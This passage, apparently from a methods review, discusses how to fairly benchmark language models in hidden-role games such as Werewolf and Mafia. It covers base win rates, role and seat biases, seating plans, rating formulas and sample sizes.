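| Ana (seer) | "I am the seer, and Ben is a werewolf." | Time to share my result. | True |
| Ben (werewolf) | "I am the real seer, and Ana is a werewolf." | She has found me, so I will claim her role. | Bluff |
| Dan (doctor) | "Finn voted against Ben yesterday." | Finn voted against Ben, so I trust him. | Mistaken |
| Cleo (werewolf) | "Eva voted against Ana yesterday." | I need to protect Ben. | False, but undecidable whether mistaken or a bluff |
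| Cleo (werewolf) | "The doctor did well to save Eva." | I should sound helpful. | True, but an accidental disclosure |
| Finn (villager) | "Ana seems nervous." | She is talking a lot. | Undecidable, because it is an opinion |

QUACK sorts false claims by side, so it would count Cleo's claim about Eva's vote as a deception. Kang and colleagues' rule would give Dan's mistake the same label as Ben's bluff. Both methods would count Cleo's remark about the doctor as true. But only the doctor and the werewolves know that Eva was attacked, so Dan can work out that Cleo is a werewolf.

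### What to log and report

For every turn, the harness should save the exact prompt, private reasoning, public statement and full game state. The prompt shows whether the player could still see the event it got wrong. Giving each game its own identifier and checking answers for names or events from other games helps catch the kind of server fault that Fan and colleagues found. Neutral player names keep real-world reputations out of the game.

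A published comparison should give separate rates for mistakes, bluffs and undecidable false claims in each role. It should also state how many claims were checkable, how many games had no checkable claims, and which model extracted the claims. People should check a sample of the claims marked false, because a random sample of all claims will contain few of them. Accidental disclosures should be counted separately, since they do not appear in any rate of false claims.

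### When mistakes help a side win

Hallucinations often cause the majority side to lose, for example when villagers exile one of their own over a vote that never took place. They can also help the minority side directly, as when a confused villager gives a werewolf a false alibi. But a mistake can help the side that makes it, too.

Suppose four Geese and one Duck are alive, and a Goose's false sighting leads the group to eject one of the other four players at random. They eject the Duck and win one time in four, and otherwise lose a Goose. If the Geese would have won 40% of such games without the ejection, and win 30% after losing a Goose, the mistake raises their chance of winning from 40% to 47.5% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.30). If the two figures are 75% and 60%, the mistake lowers their chance from 75% to 70%.

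Yuan and colleagues' results do not show which effect is more common. When they removed the images and gave GPT-5.5 only text descriptions, its spatial hallucination rate rose from 12.4% to 17.4%, and the Geese's win rate rose from 76.7% to 80.0%. That is one extra win in 30 games, far too small a difference to show that hallucination helped, but the win rate alone would not have revealed that the players' accounts had become less accurate.

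## Correcting for roles and seats that win more often

Two equally good models can have different win rates because they drew different roles. Suppose two models each win 70% of their games as a werewolf and 40% as a villager. Each plays 60 games, but the first is a werewolf in 30 of them and the second in only 15. The first can expect to win 55% of its games and the second 47.5%, a gap of 7.5 points that comes entirely from the roles.

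Random dealing rarely produces a gap that large. With two werewolves among eight players, a model is a werewolf in 15 of 60 games on average, and in 9 to 21 of them about 95% of the time. For these two models, that range corresponds to overall win rates between 44.5% and 50.5%, which is still enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models. Over 600 games, the range of win rates shrinks to about two percentage points.

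The first step in correcting for roles, before comparing models, is to find the base rate, which is how often a role or side wins under stated conditions of play.

### Deriving a base rate for Werewolf

The simplest base rate assumes that players learn nothing from each other. The 23% given earlier for eight-player Werewolf is such a rate: no seer or doctor helps the village, and every vote exiles a random survivor. Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, solves such games with a recurrence, a formula that builds each answer from the answers for smaller games. If *n* players are alive at a vote and *m* of them are werewolves, the village's chance of winning is

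*v*(*n*, *m*) = (*m*/*n*) × *v*(*n* − 2, *m* − 1) + ((*n* − *m*)/*n*) × *v*(*n* − 2, *m*).

The number of players falls by two each time because the vote removes one and the next night's kill removes another. The chance is 1 when no werewolves are left and 0 when they make up at least half of the survivors. Working up from the smallest game gives:

- With three players and one werewolf, the village has one vote left and wins 1/3 of the time.
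- With five players and one werewolf, it wins at once 1/5 of the time and otherwise gets the three-player vote. That makes 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15.
- With five players and two werewolves, it must exile a werewolf now and again at the next vote. That makes 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15.
- With seven players and two werewolves, which is the position after the first night, the chance is 2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 8/35, or about 23%.

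Small changes to the rules change this figure a lot. Adding a ninth player as a villager lowers the village's chance of winning to 5/32 (16%). The village still gets three votes, but with eight, six and four survivors instead of seven, five and three, so each vote is less likely to eliminate a werewolf. Adding a tenth player raises the chance to 30%. Migdał describes the same odd-even effect in a version that starts with a vote, where a lone mafioso wins 37.5% of games against three citizens and 40.6% against eight.

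The rule for ending the game also affects the base rate. If the eight-player game opened with a vote, the village would win 16% of games when the werewolves win by making up half of the survivors. It would win 45% under Migdał's rules, where play continues until one side is gone. A base rate from one version of Werewolf is therefore not much use for another.

### Why a seer changes so much

Without special roles, the village cannot do better than random voting against careful opponents. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, prove this by describing a strategy for the citizens. All players announce a number at the same moment, add the numbers up, divide by the number of players, and use the remainder to pick whom to eliminate. The choice is random as long as one player picks a number at random, and the citizens can enforce the result while they have a majority. No other scheme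 does better, because the mafia can follow it too and look exactly like citizens. The same argument holds for the eight-player game above, provided the village has to exile someone at every vote. If a village of language models wins much more than 23% of such games, the werewolves must be giving themselves away.

Braverman and colleagues also work out how large the mafia has to be for an even contest in a very large game. Without detectives, the mafia has to grow with the square root of the number of players, so a game four times as large needs twice as many mafia. With even one detective, the mafia has to grow in proportion to the number of players, so the same game needs four times as many. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) argues that the square-root theorem fails under its original conditions, but confirms the conclusion with tighter bounds.

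These results concern very large groups, and the one about detectives assumes that players can vote anonymously and exchange secret messages, which the benchmarks discussed here do not allow. They therefore cannot supply a base rate for eight players, but they explain why it is so hard to predict the winner from a count of two werewolves and six villagers once one villager can investigate.

### Game Arena's attempt to balance the rules

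Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured base rates by putting Gemini 3 Pro in all eight seats, with the usual seer and doctor, and running 500 games under each of four sets of rules.

| Rule set | Changed from the row above | Village wins (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 73.4% (69.5–77.3) |
| No self-protection | The doctor may not protect itself | 72.4% (68.5–76.3) |
| Fixed order | A tied vote removes nobody, and players speak and vote in a fixed order | 60.6% (56.3–64.9) |
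| Balanced | The doctor may not protect the same player two nights in a row, and the first speaker and first voter rotate | 56.7% (52.4–61.0) |

In pilot games, the researchers saw the seer announce its role straight away and the doctor protect it every night, so the werewolves could never kill it. To prevent this, they banned the doctor from protecting the same player repeatedly. The doctor also cannot protect itself, and rotation stops any player from always speaking or voting first.

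The new rule on ties also hurts the village, though less obviously. Under the standard rules, a tie led to a random exile. Now no one is exiled, and the werewolves kill again that night. In the random-vote game above, a tie at the first vote would cut the village's chance of winning from 23% to 8%. The rule also cancels a kill when the two werewolves disagree, but this should rarely happen because the second werewolf sees the first one's vote.

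Only the ban on self-protection was tested alone, and it made no clear difference. The village's win rate fell most, by 11.8 points, when the new tie rule and the fixed speaking order were introduced together. It fell by 3.9 points (95% confidence interval from a 10-point fall to a 2-point rise) when the ban on repeated protection, which was aimed at the main problem, was introduced together with rotation. The tie rule probably did more to balance the game than the ban on repeated protection, though the speaking order could also have contributed.

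Even under the balanced rules, the average player wins more than half of its games, because the village still has the advantage and holds three quarters of the seats. If all models were equally good, each would win about 53% of its games under the balanced rules and 62% under the standard ones. A 55% win rate is therefore above average under the balanced rules but below average under the standard ones.

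A side's base win rate depends on the players as well as the rules, so rules that are balanced for one model can be very lopsided for another. The village wins 23% of games when players vote at random and have no special roles, and 73% when Gemini 3 Pro plays with a seer and a doctor. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues accept that these figures would change with another model and use them as a guide to the effect of rule changes. In He and colleagues' six-player Werewolf, the werewolves won 37% of games when GPT-5-mini filled every seat and 90% when Gemma3-12B did, under identical rules.

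### How large the role gaps are in SocialGym

He and colleagues also gave each of ten models two ratings in each of six hidden-role games, one for the minority side and one for the majority side. They call the difference between a model's two ratings its role gap. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of games and a player with a 200-point lead 76%.

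The gap exceeded 100 points in 37 of the 60 combinations of model and game, and the median gap was 190 points. Each rating is based on only about 27 games, so even a model with no true gap would show a gap of more than 100 points nearly 30% of the time. Chance alone would produce gaps that large in about 17 of the 60 combinations, and a median gap of roughly 65 points, so it doesn't explain most of the reported gaps.

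To find out how much of each gap comes from the game itself, He and colleagues ran games in which every player moved at random. In Chameleon, random play gives the Chameleon a 200-point lead. They subtracted these random-play gaps from the models' gaps. They also ran self-play for every game except Insider.

| Game | Models with a higher rating on the minority side | Average gap after subtracting random play | Minority win rate in self-play, lowest to highest model |
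|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | 8 of 10 | −23 | 37–90% |
| Resistance | 7 of 10 | +123 | 15–100% |
| Spyfall | 0 of 10 | +169 | 20–62% |
| Chameleon | 10 of 10 | +138 | 90–100% |
| Undercover | 2 of 10 | −282 | 0–67% |
| Insider | 8 of 10 | +58 | Not tested |

In Spyfall, one player has to hide that they do not know the location everyone else was told. In Undercover, the minority players receive a slightly different secret word and have to work out that theirs is different. In Insider, one player secretly knows the word the others are trying to guess.

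The correction can reverse a conclusion. All ten models have lower ratings as the Spy in Spyfall, but random Spies do worse still, so the models are reducing a handicap built into the game rather than showing a weakness in deception. Most models' higher ratings as werewolves do not by themselves show a talent for deception, because random play gives the werewolves at least as large an advantage on average. Qwen3-1.7B's rating is 52 points higher as the Chameleon than as a citizen, but random play gives the Chameleon a 200-point advantage, so the model does 148 points worse in the role than random play would predict.

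#### Where random play and self-play disagree

The Resistance is balanced under random play, yet in self-play the Spies won 15% of games with Qwen3-1.7B and 100% with Qwen2.5-3B. He et al. conclude that the Spies' usual advantage comes from the models rather than the game.

The game looks balanced under random play only because random Spies often fail to sabotage missions. The random player picks uniformly among the legal options, so a random Spy on a mission would let it succeed about half of the time. In this setup, 79% of randomly chosen teams contain a Spy. If the teams stayed random but Spies always sabotaged their missions, about 79% of missions would fail, and the Spies would win about 93% of games. A model playing as a Spy can therefore beat the random baseline just by understanding its goal, without any skill at deception.

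Self-play has a different weakness. It tests a model's deception against its own ability to detect it, so a low win rate for the werewolves can mean poor werewolves or excellent villagers. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 37% of games against GPT-5-mini villagers, but 89% against the other models in the tournament. Most of the difference probably comes from facing weaker villagers, so using the self-play figure as the base rate would exaggerate GPT-5-mini's skill as a werewolf in the tournament.

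The most useful base rate for judging a model in a tournament is each role's average win rate across all models in that tournament, because those games share the same rules, harness and mix of players. Random play is still worth running as a check on the rules, provided the random players at least pursue their side's goal.

### The mafia's advantage in MindGames

The MindGames competition compares roles without any separate baseline games. In *MINDGAMES*, Wang and colleagues define a model's role advantage as

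role advantage = win rate in that role − average of the model's win rates across all roles.

Each model's score in a role is compared with its own average, so strong and weak models can appear on the same chart. In Secret Mafia, models consistently scored above their average as mafia and tended to score below it as detective, doctor or villager. In Codenames, where two teams have matching roles, the differences were centred on zero.

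The formula makes the two sides look less alike than they are. Suppose a model wins 60% of its games as mafia and 40% in each of the three village roles. Subtracting its four-role average of 45% gives the mafia role an advantage of 15 points and each village role a disadvantage of 5, while the actual gap between the sides is 20 points. With one mafia role and three village roles, the mafia role is always three times as far from zero as the average village role.

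Much of the mafia's advantage probably comes from the line-up. After a successful first kill, two mafia face three others. By the calculation above, random voting without special roles then gives the village 2 wins in 15, or 13%, and the mafia 87%. One team in the competition reported that its changes raised its agent's win rate from 16% to 60% on the village side, while its mafia win rate stayed between 88% and 96%. The agent's starting win rates are close to what random voting produces, so the large gap between them need not reflect a difference in skill between roles.

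A role's base win rate also limits how much it can improve. Another team reported a ninefold improvement for the village and a 2.5-fold improvement for the mafia. A side that already wins 40% of its games can raise its win rate at most 2.5-fold, so comparing multiples exaggerates progress on the side that usually loses.

Two features of the data also make the exact size of the mafia's advantage uncertain. Removals for invalid voting tend to help the mafia. The released records also omit anyone killed before their first turn, so a villager who died on the first night does not count towards the villagers' win rate. Neither problem is likely to account for an advantage that appears in both stages of the competition.

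### Seats, speaking order and names

Two players with the same role can have different chances of winning because of where they sit. Costa and Vicente (*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, 2025) measured this in Mini-Mafia, a game with one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso always kills a random villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then speak in random order for two rounds and vote. The detective and the mafioso usually accuse each other, and the remaining villager has to decide whom to believe.

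Over 14,000 games with ten models, the player who spoke last had a clear advantage, unless it was the villager.

| Role | Win rate overall | Win rate when speaking last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 64.6% | 71.7% | +7.1 points |
| Mafioso | 35.4% | 41.5% | +6.0 points |
| Villager | 64.6% | 63.6% | −1.0 point |

The overall rate includes the games in which the player spoke last, so these differences understate the effect. If each player speaks last in a third of games, detectives who do not speak last win about 61% of the time, nearly 11 percentage points less often than those who do. This is probably because the other side cannot answer the final accusation. Mini-Mafia may be close to the worst case, since a single undecided villager usually settles the game. The effect could be smaller in an eight-player game, where there are more voters to persuade.

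Players' names matter less. Players called Bob won 56.0% of their games and players called Diana 53.8%, with Alice and Charlie in between. The difference of 2.2 points between Bob and Diana has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.7 points. Comparing the highest and lowest of four names exaggerates the difference a little, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Costa and Vicente also mention a mild bias towards male names, but that difference is only 0.4 points, about the size of its standard error, so the data do not establish it.

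These effects bias a comparison only if some models get the good seats or names more often than others. With random speaking order, a model that plays detective in 60 games of Mini-Mafia will speak last in about 20, give or take four. Speaking last in four extra games raises its win rate by less than one point. A harness that always lists the models in the same order is a much greater risk, because one model could then speak last in every game.

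He et al. checked for seat effects by fitting separate ratings to early and late seats. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This suggests that seat has little effect on the ranking, but it does not show that seats are equal, because the rankings would still match perfectly if every model gained 100 points from sitting late.

Some benchmarks let players influence when they speak, as Werewolf Arena does through bidding. Getting to speak last then partly reflects skill, so correcting for speaking order would remove some of what the benchmark is meant to measure.

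### What each correction leaves behind

*Reporting win rates by role.* Wang and colleagues recommend publishing role-conditioned win rates next to the overall figure. This would have exposed the problem in the opening example, since both models would show 70% and 40%. Splitting the results by role removes the bias from the role mix, but the smaller samples make each figure much less precise. Out of 60 eight-player games, a model plays a werewolf in about 15 and the seer in seven or eight. If it wins 10 of 15 as a werewolf, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 85%.

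*Using the same role weights for every model.* A benchmark that needs a single number can average the role-conditioned win rates with fixed weights. In the opening example, both models score 55% if the two sides count equally, and both score 47.5% if the werewolf side counts for a quarter, as it does in a random deal. Either choice removes the false gap. But the choice can decide which of two different models comes first:

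| | As a werewolf | As a villager | Sides weighted equally | Weighted as dealt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 40% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Model B | 50% | 48% | 49% | 48.5% |

Equal weights suit a benchmark meant to measure deception and detection as equally important abilities. Weights that match how often each role is dealt instead estimate how often the model would win from a random seat. Giving equal weight to the four individual roles is harder to justify, because each game as the seer would then count four times as much as a game as an ordinary villager, and a few lucky seer games could move the total. Whoever runs the comparison should fix the weights before seeing the results. Some rating methods set the weights automatically, and those weights need the same scrutiny.

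*Rotating roles and seats.* In a balanced schedule, every model plays each role as often as the other models do, so the raw win rates need no reweighting. He and colleagues have each pair of models play equally often on each side and shuffle the seats. Wang and colleagues offer a fixed schedule of 96 Secret Mafia games for future agents, balanced over seats and with the usual proportions of roles. Each new agent plays 32 games as mafia, 32 as a villager, and 16 each as the doctor and the detective.

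Rotating roles treats the models fairly, but it reveals little about which is better when one side almost always wins. When GPT-4o played Undercover against itself, the majority won all 30 games. If two similar models swapped sides, each would probably win all of its majority games and lose all of its minority games. Both would then have a 50% win rate even if one was noticeably better, and playing more rotated games would hardly help. This is a good reason to balance the game's rules before rotating roles.

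One correction is to replay the same deal with the models swapped, as Game Arena does in poker. It shuffles the cards in advance, has two models play 100 hands, then has them replay the same hands with seats and cards exchanged. A model that received good cards the first time has to play against them the second time. In a hidden-role game between single-model teams, the equivalent is to keep every name, seat and role fixed and swap the models playing the two sides.

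Suppose models A and B play 100 deals of Werewolf twice, swapping sides for the second game. The werewolves win both games in 40 deals, and the village wins both in 20. Each model wins one game in each of those 60 deals, so they provide no evidence about which model is better. Of the remaining deals, A wins both games in 25 and B wins both in 15. A's overall win rate is 55%, but the evidence that A is better comes entirely from its lead of 25 to 15.

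Swapping achieves less in Werewolf than in poker. Poker deals involve a lot of luck in the cards, whereas a Werewolf deal only assigns roles, seats and names, and a balanced schedule already balances most of that. The players' choices also add new randomness each time a deal is played. He et al. replayed identical deals of Survivor, a voting game without hidden roles, and a different player won in 73% of them, although the models, seats and rules had not changed.

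None of these corrections would remove the difference between GPT-5-mini's results as a werewolf in self-play and in the tournament. In both settings it played under the same rules with another copy of itself as its partner, and only the villagers were different.

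## Choosing teammates and opponents

A model's win rate depends on who else is playing, as GPT-5-mini's results as a werewolf show. The seating plan, which determines who fills the other seats, matters as much as the rules. The table compares five plans. Its last column gives the number of eight-player Werewolf games needed for each of ten models to play at least 100 games on each side.

| Seating plan | What stays constant | What gets mixed into the score | Games |
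|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based bots in all other seats | How every other player decides | Skill at exploiting the bots' habits | 2,000 |
| Single-model teams, every pair meeting | The opponents, except that no model meets itself | How well copies of a model work together | 1,000 |
| Fully mixed tables | Only the average company, over many games | The luck of good or bad teammates | 500 |
| One tested model among fixed companions | Which models fill the other seats | How well the model suits those companions | 2,000 for each set of companions |
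| Frozen reference pool | The pool and the schedule | How well the model suits the pool, which ages | 2,000 |

Fully mixed tables are less efficient than they look. Each game produces a result for eight players at once, but each result is much weaker evidence about the player than a win by a single-model team is about its model.

### Rule-based bots and human games

Bots cost almost nothing to run, and they don't change when a company updates or retires a model. He et al. used the crudest kind, a random player, as a fixed point for their ratings. In each hidden-role game, it filled the opposing side for 15 matches per model. The median model rated 205 points above it, equivalent to winning about 76% of matches. Beating a random player takes little deduction, and a model can't persuade a bot that ignores conversation, like those in AvalonBench.

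Games played by people are another outside standard. *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust* (Bauer, 2025) compared language models with rule-based agents and people in Secret Hitler, a game in which a liberal majority faces a few fascists, one of whom is Hitler. Each round, the players vote on a government, which then chooses a policy in secret, so a fascist in office can blame a bad policy on somebody else.

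The rule-based agents voted as expert human players did 86.7% of the time, compared with 59.7% for Llama 3.1 70B. Votes on a government are yes or no, so random guessing would match half of them. A matching vote can't be credited to a strong teammate, as a win can. But agreement with experts is a good measure only if the experts voted well, and the rule-based agents' high score suggests that a few simple rules reproduce most expert votes.

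Bauer also found that the models' games were roughly 40% shorter than human games, and attributed this to fascists failing to keep up their deception. This is plausible, but game length depends on every player, and careless liberals can also end a game early.

### Single-model teams in SocialGym

In SocialGym, each pair of models plays each hidden-role game six times, and each model takes the minority side in three of those matches. Ten models form 45 pairs, so the schedule takes 270 matches per game. Each model plays 54 of them, 27 on each side. Three matches per side are far too few to judge any one matchup, so the ratings depend on adding up results over nine opponents.

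Filling a team with copies of one model suits someone who plans to deploy those copies together, but it is less informative about how the model would do among unfamiliar players. Copies may reason alike and agree quickly, which helps when they are right but leaves no one to correct them when they are wrong. Differences in writing style can also reveal who is on which team, as Bailis and colleagues found in Werewolf Arena.

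### Dilution: one seat or six

Suppose a village of six votes once and wins if at least four members vote for a werewolf. Each member votes independently and is correct 60% of the time if played by model A and 50% of the time if played by model B.

| Village | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Six seats played by B | 34.4% |
| One seat played by A, five by B | 37.5% |
| Six seats played by A | 54.4% |

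Replacing one model with another in all six village seats raises the village's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, while making the same replacement in one seat raises it by three. A three-point gap from mixed tables can therefore reflect as large a difference in skill as a 20-point gap from single-model teams, but detecting it takes about 40 times as many games.

Multiplying the smaller gap by six does not reliably recover the larger one, because strong teammates can hide almost all of the difference between two villagers. One seat decides the vote only when exactly three of the other five members vote correctly. If a model that is right 90% of the time filled those five seats, that split would be rare, and replacing B with A in the last seat would add only 0.7 points.

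Dilution also affects villagers more than werewolves, because a villager is one of six on its team and a werewolf is one of two. At a mixed table, a model's results therefore usually reflect its skill at deceiving more clearly than its skill at detecting.

Published ratings fit this pattern. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' mixed tables, the best of eight models is rated 151 Elo points above the worst. In SocialGym's Werewolf, where each team uses a single model, the gap is 725 points. Dilution probably explains only part of the difference, because SocialGym's models are much less alike, and the smallest has 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini, the only model in both pools, came last in Game Arena's Werewolf and first in SocialGym's hidden-role games overall, so its rank depends more on the other models in the pool than on its own ability.

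### Dividing the credit at a mixed table

If a schedule combines models at random, good and bad teammates even out over thousands of games. It then becomes possible to ask what happens to a team when one member changes. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do this with a substitution index. They group the players who share a role, such as the four ordinary villagers, and calculate *V*(*C*), the share of its games that a group *C* won. For models *a* and *b*, the index is

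*S*(*a*, *b*) = average of [*V*(*C*) − *V*(*C* with *b* in place of *a*)],

taken over all groups that contain *a*. If *a* fills two seats in a group, *b* replaces only one of them.

The formula and the explanation printed beside it give the sign opposite meanings. If a group wins 60% of its games with *a* in that seat and 50% with *b*, the formula gives +10 points, so a positive value favours keeping *a*. But according to the explanation, a positive value means that replacing *a* with *b* helps. Anyone reusing the index should check what the sign means on a pair of models whose relative strength is already clear.

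Gemini 3 Pro improved every group it joined, regardless of its role or the model it replaced. GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast were generally weak additions, and for some other models the result depended on the role. These results mostly match the leaderboard order. The index is useful for showing what a model adds to a team, but it can't separate cooperation from individual skill, because a villager who spots werewolves would score well even if it persuaded nobody of anything else.

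Each group may also play relatively few games. Eight models can fill four villager seats in 330 ways, so even 31,472 games provide only about 95 per group if all groups are equally common.

In a separate analysis, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked the 28 possible pairs of models. One pair beats another when both its members win a game that both members of the other pair lose. The ranking was inconclusive because many pairs were only a few Elo points apart and the top three tied in the number of other pairs they beat. The researchers report that 368 of the 756 comparisons (48%) are empty, and suggest that this may partly explain the inconclusive result.

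Most of those gaps follow from the definition, however. Pairs that share a model, such as A and B against A and C, cannot be compared, which rules out 336 of the 756 comparisons. Only 32 of the other 420 are empty. More games could fill those, but the bigger problem is probably that a pair holds just two of the eight seats, so the other six players dilute its results as well.

### Fixed companions: the Mini-Mafia model

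Costa and Vicente tested models in Mini-Mafia, a game in which a villager has to choose between a mafioso and a detective. The tested model took one role and a fixed companion model took the other two. Ten tested models, three roles and five companion models make 150 line-ups, but only 140 are distinct, because the five that give every role to the same model are each counted three times. They ran 100 games with each distinct line-up.

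With one seat per role, dilution is much less of a problem than in a large village. The researchers could also go further than an average and propose a formula for how the three roles combine:

logit(*p*) = *v*(*m* − *d*)

Here *p* is the probability that the mafioso wins, and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at 50%. The other letters stand for one ability in each role:

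- *m*, deception, is how convincingly a model defends itself as the mafioso.
- *d*, disclosure, is how effectively it passes on what it knows as the detective.
- *v*, detection, is how strongly its vote as the villager responds to the difference between the other two.

Ten models need only 30 such numbers, which then predict the results of all 1,000 possible seatings.

The formula follows from three assumptions. First, the result depends only on *v* and on the difference between *m* and *d*. Second, a villager facing an equally convincing mafioso and detective votes at random. Third, a villager with *v* = 0 always votes at random. If the differences are small, logit(*p*) is approximately a constant plus terms in *v*, in *m* − *d*, in their squares and in their product. Under the second and third assumptions, every term except the product is zero.

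Only relative values matter, because adding the same amount to every *m* and *d* changes nothing, and neither does doubling every *m* and *d* while halving every *v*. Costa and Vicente therefore set the average *m* to 0 and the average *v* to 1.

#### What a high detection score means

The table gives the mafioso's chance of winning against two villagers.

| | Villager with *v* = 1 | Villager with *v* = 0.2 |
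|---|---|---|
| Mafioso more convincing (*m* − *d* = 1) | 73% | 55% |
| Detective more convincing (*m* − *d* = −1) | 27% | 45% |

A villager with a higher *v* follows the more convincing speaker more reliably, so it does better when the detective is more convincing and worse when the mafioso is. *v* therefore measures responsiveness rather than an ability to detect lies. A high *v* usually went with a high win rate because the detective's side won more often in most of the tested seatings. The formula also allows a negative *v*, for a villager that tends to side with the less convincing speaker.

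#### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Costa and Vicente repeatedly set aside 28 of the 140 seatings, estimated the 30 numbers from the other 112, and used them to predict the results of the 28. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened. A perfect score is 0, and a guess of 50% for a single game always scores 0.25 because the result is either 0 or 1.

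Here they compared each prediction with the win rate over 100 games, so the scores are much smaller. If the formula predicts 60% and the mafioso wins 50 of 100 games, that seating scores 0.01. The formula's average score was 0.0073, which is 76.6% lower than the 0.0312 for a constant guess.

Costa and Vicente describe their baseline as a constant guess of 50%, but that guess would score about 0.052 on their published win counts. A constant guess of 35.4%, the mafioso's average win rate, would score 0.031. The reported baseline therefore probably uses the average, which is harder to beat, so the result is better than their description implies.

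A Brier score of 0.0073 corresponds to a typical error of 8.5 percentage points. Chance variation over 100 games would produce a score of about 0.002 even if every prediction were exactly right. Removing that variation leaves an error of about seven points, which is small enough for a rough forecast but too large to rank two similar models. The biggest errors occurred when the formula gave the mafioso a high chance of winning. Costa and Vicente expected this, because the approximation behind the formula assumes small differences.

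The scores also depend on the prompt. When the researchers replaced the long description of the rules with a 12-word prompt, the new deception scores correlated only 0.5 with the original ones.

#### The untested seatings

In each of the 140 seatings the researchers tested, one model holds at least two roles. They tested none of the 720 possible seatings with three different models, and they say their validation does not extend to seatings they did not test.

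The choice of models for the other roles could affect scores if models trust text that resembles their own. A tested mafioso always faced a detective and a villager played by a single model, so the villager would be more likely to trust the detective, lowering the mafioso's score. When the detective was tested, the villager shared a model with the mafioso and would be more likely to trust the mafioso instead.

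The published counts for the five companion models, each of which appears equally often in every role, allow a rough check. The mafioso won 30.7% of games when the villager shared a model with the detective and 33.2% when the villager shared one with the mafioso. The difference is in the expected direction, but chance could explain it, so any effect is probably small. A few dozen seatings with three different models would test the formula much more directly.

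### The MindGames reference pool

In a round-robin schedule, adding an eleventh model changes the pool for the other ten, and a retired model can no longer play anyone. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list this turnover among their unsolved problems. A reference pool avoids the problem by testing every new model against the same players.

*MINDGAMES* provides such a pool, called MG-Ref. It consists of top-ranked entries from the final stage of the small-model division that seldom caused errors, frozen as they were submitted. A new agent plays them offline on the 96-game schedule described earlier, then receives a rating and the same kinds of error counts as the agents in the audit. The earlier agents don't have to play again, and because the division allowed only open-weight models, no company can withdraw them.

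Choosing players that make few errors should reduce the number of games that end in another player's forfeit. Their "top-ranked" status is a weaker reason to choose them, since nearly every game in that division contained an error. All the players also have fewer than nine billion parameters, so a frontier model might beat them so often that its results would look the same as another frontier model's. As a villager, it would also depend on weak teammates. Developers can also practise against a public pool until they have learned how its players behave.

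A benchmark can replace an ageing pool of teammates and opponents and keep its old results comparable by running several models against both pools. Those models' scores show how the two scales relate, provided the models rank in the same order on both.

### When a ranking can reverse

A different pool of teammates and opponents can change the size of every gap between models without changing their order. Under the Mini-Mafia formula, two mafiosos swap places only if the villager's *v* is negative, and two villagers with positive *v* swap places whenever the more convincing speaker changes from the detective to the mafioso.

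Rankings can also reverse when one model is especially good at beating weak players. In Game Arena's poker, Grok 4 finished third of ten by chips won, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It did best against GPT-5 mini, winning 90% of their matches. Grok 4 might well have ranked lower in a pool without such a weak opponent.

An evaluator can test for a reversal by calculating model A's lead over model B for each set of companions and comparing the leads. Costa and Vicente's win counts provide two examples, each with 100 games per model and companion.

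| Models and role | Wins with first companion | Wins with second companion | Change in lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as villager | 93 and 71 (GPT-5 Mini) | 43 and 59 (Mistral 7B) | 38 points (21–55) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 Mini as mafioso | 55 and 47 (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 37 and 49 (GPT-5 Mini) | 20 points (1–39) |

Both pairs change order, but the evidence is much stronger for the first. Ten models and five companions allow 450 such comparisons in each role. About 22 of them would have an interval that excludes zero by chance, and the second row could easily be one of these. The first row's change of 38 points is too large to dismiss as chance, so Claude Opus 4.1's lead as villager almost certainly depends on who is speaking. It is less certain that Gemini is better in Mistral's company, because its 16-point lead there has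 an interval from 2 to 30 points and the pair was picked because its order reversed.

The formula explains part of this. Mistral 7B is about equally convincing as a mafioso and as a detective, so a responsive villager has little difference to respond to. But in the same seat, Grok 3 Mini won 70 of 100 games and Claude Opus 4.1 won 43, a gap the formula does not easily explain.

In a broader check, He and colleagues recalculated each model's rating against the three strongest, the four middle and the three weakest opponents. The ratings changed by only eight Elo points on average, which is good evidence that the overall ranking does not depend on the choice of opponents within that pool. However, the check combines results from 18 different games, most without hidden roles, and from both sides of each game, so it could miss a model that beats only weak villagers when playing as a werewolf.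 Repeating the check for werewolves alone would leave at most nine games against the three strongest opponents, far too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Without running new games, the evaluator can remove each model from the pool in turn and recalculate the ranking of the others. If two models swap places when a third is removed, their order depends on that third model. This check cannot show how the models would rank against players stronger than any in the pool, so a new benchmark should include at least one weak and one strong set of teammates and opponents from the start. If the order differs between the two sets, publishing both rankings is more informative than averaging them.

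## Deciding how many games are enough

Even when two equally good models play the same roles with the same other players, they will rarely win the same number of games. The size of this chance difference depends mainly on how many games they play, so an evaluator should choose that number before starting.

### The margin of error on one win rate

If a model's true win rate is *p* and it plays *n* independent games, the standard error of its observed win rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 50%, that is nine percentage points after 30 games, five after 100 and 1.6 after 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many games.

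The simplest 95% confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. This fails near 0% and 100%, because a model that loses every game gets a standard error of zero and an interval with no width. The Wilson interval avoids the problem by including every true win rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed one. For an observed win rate *w* and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

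[*w* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

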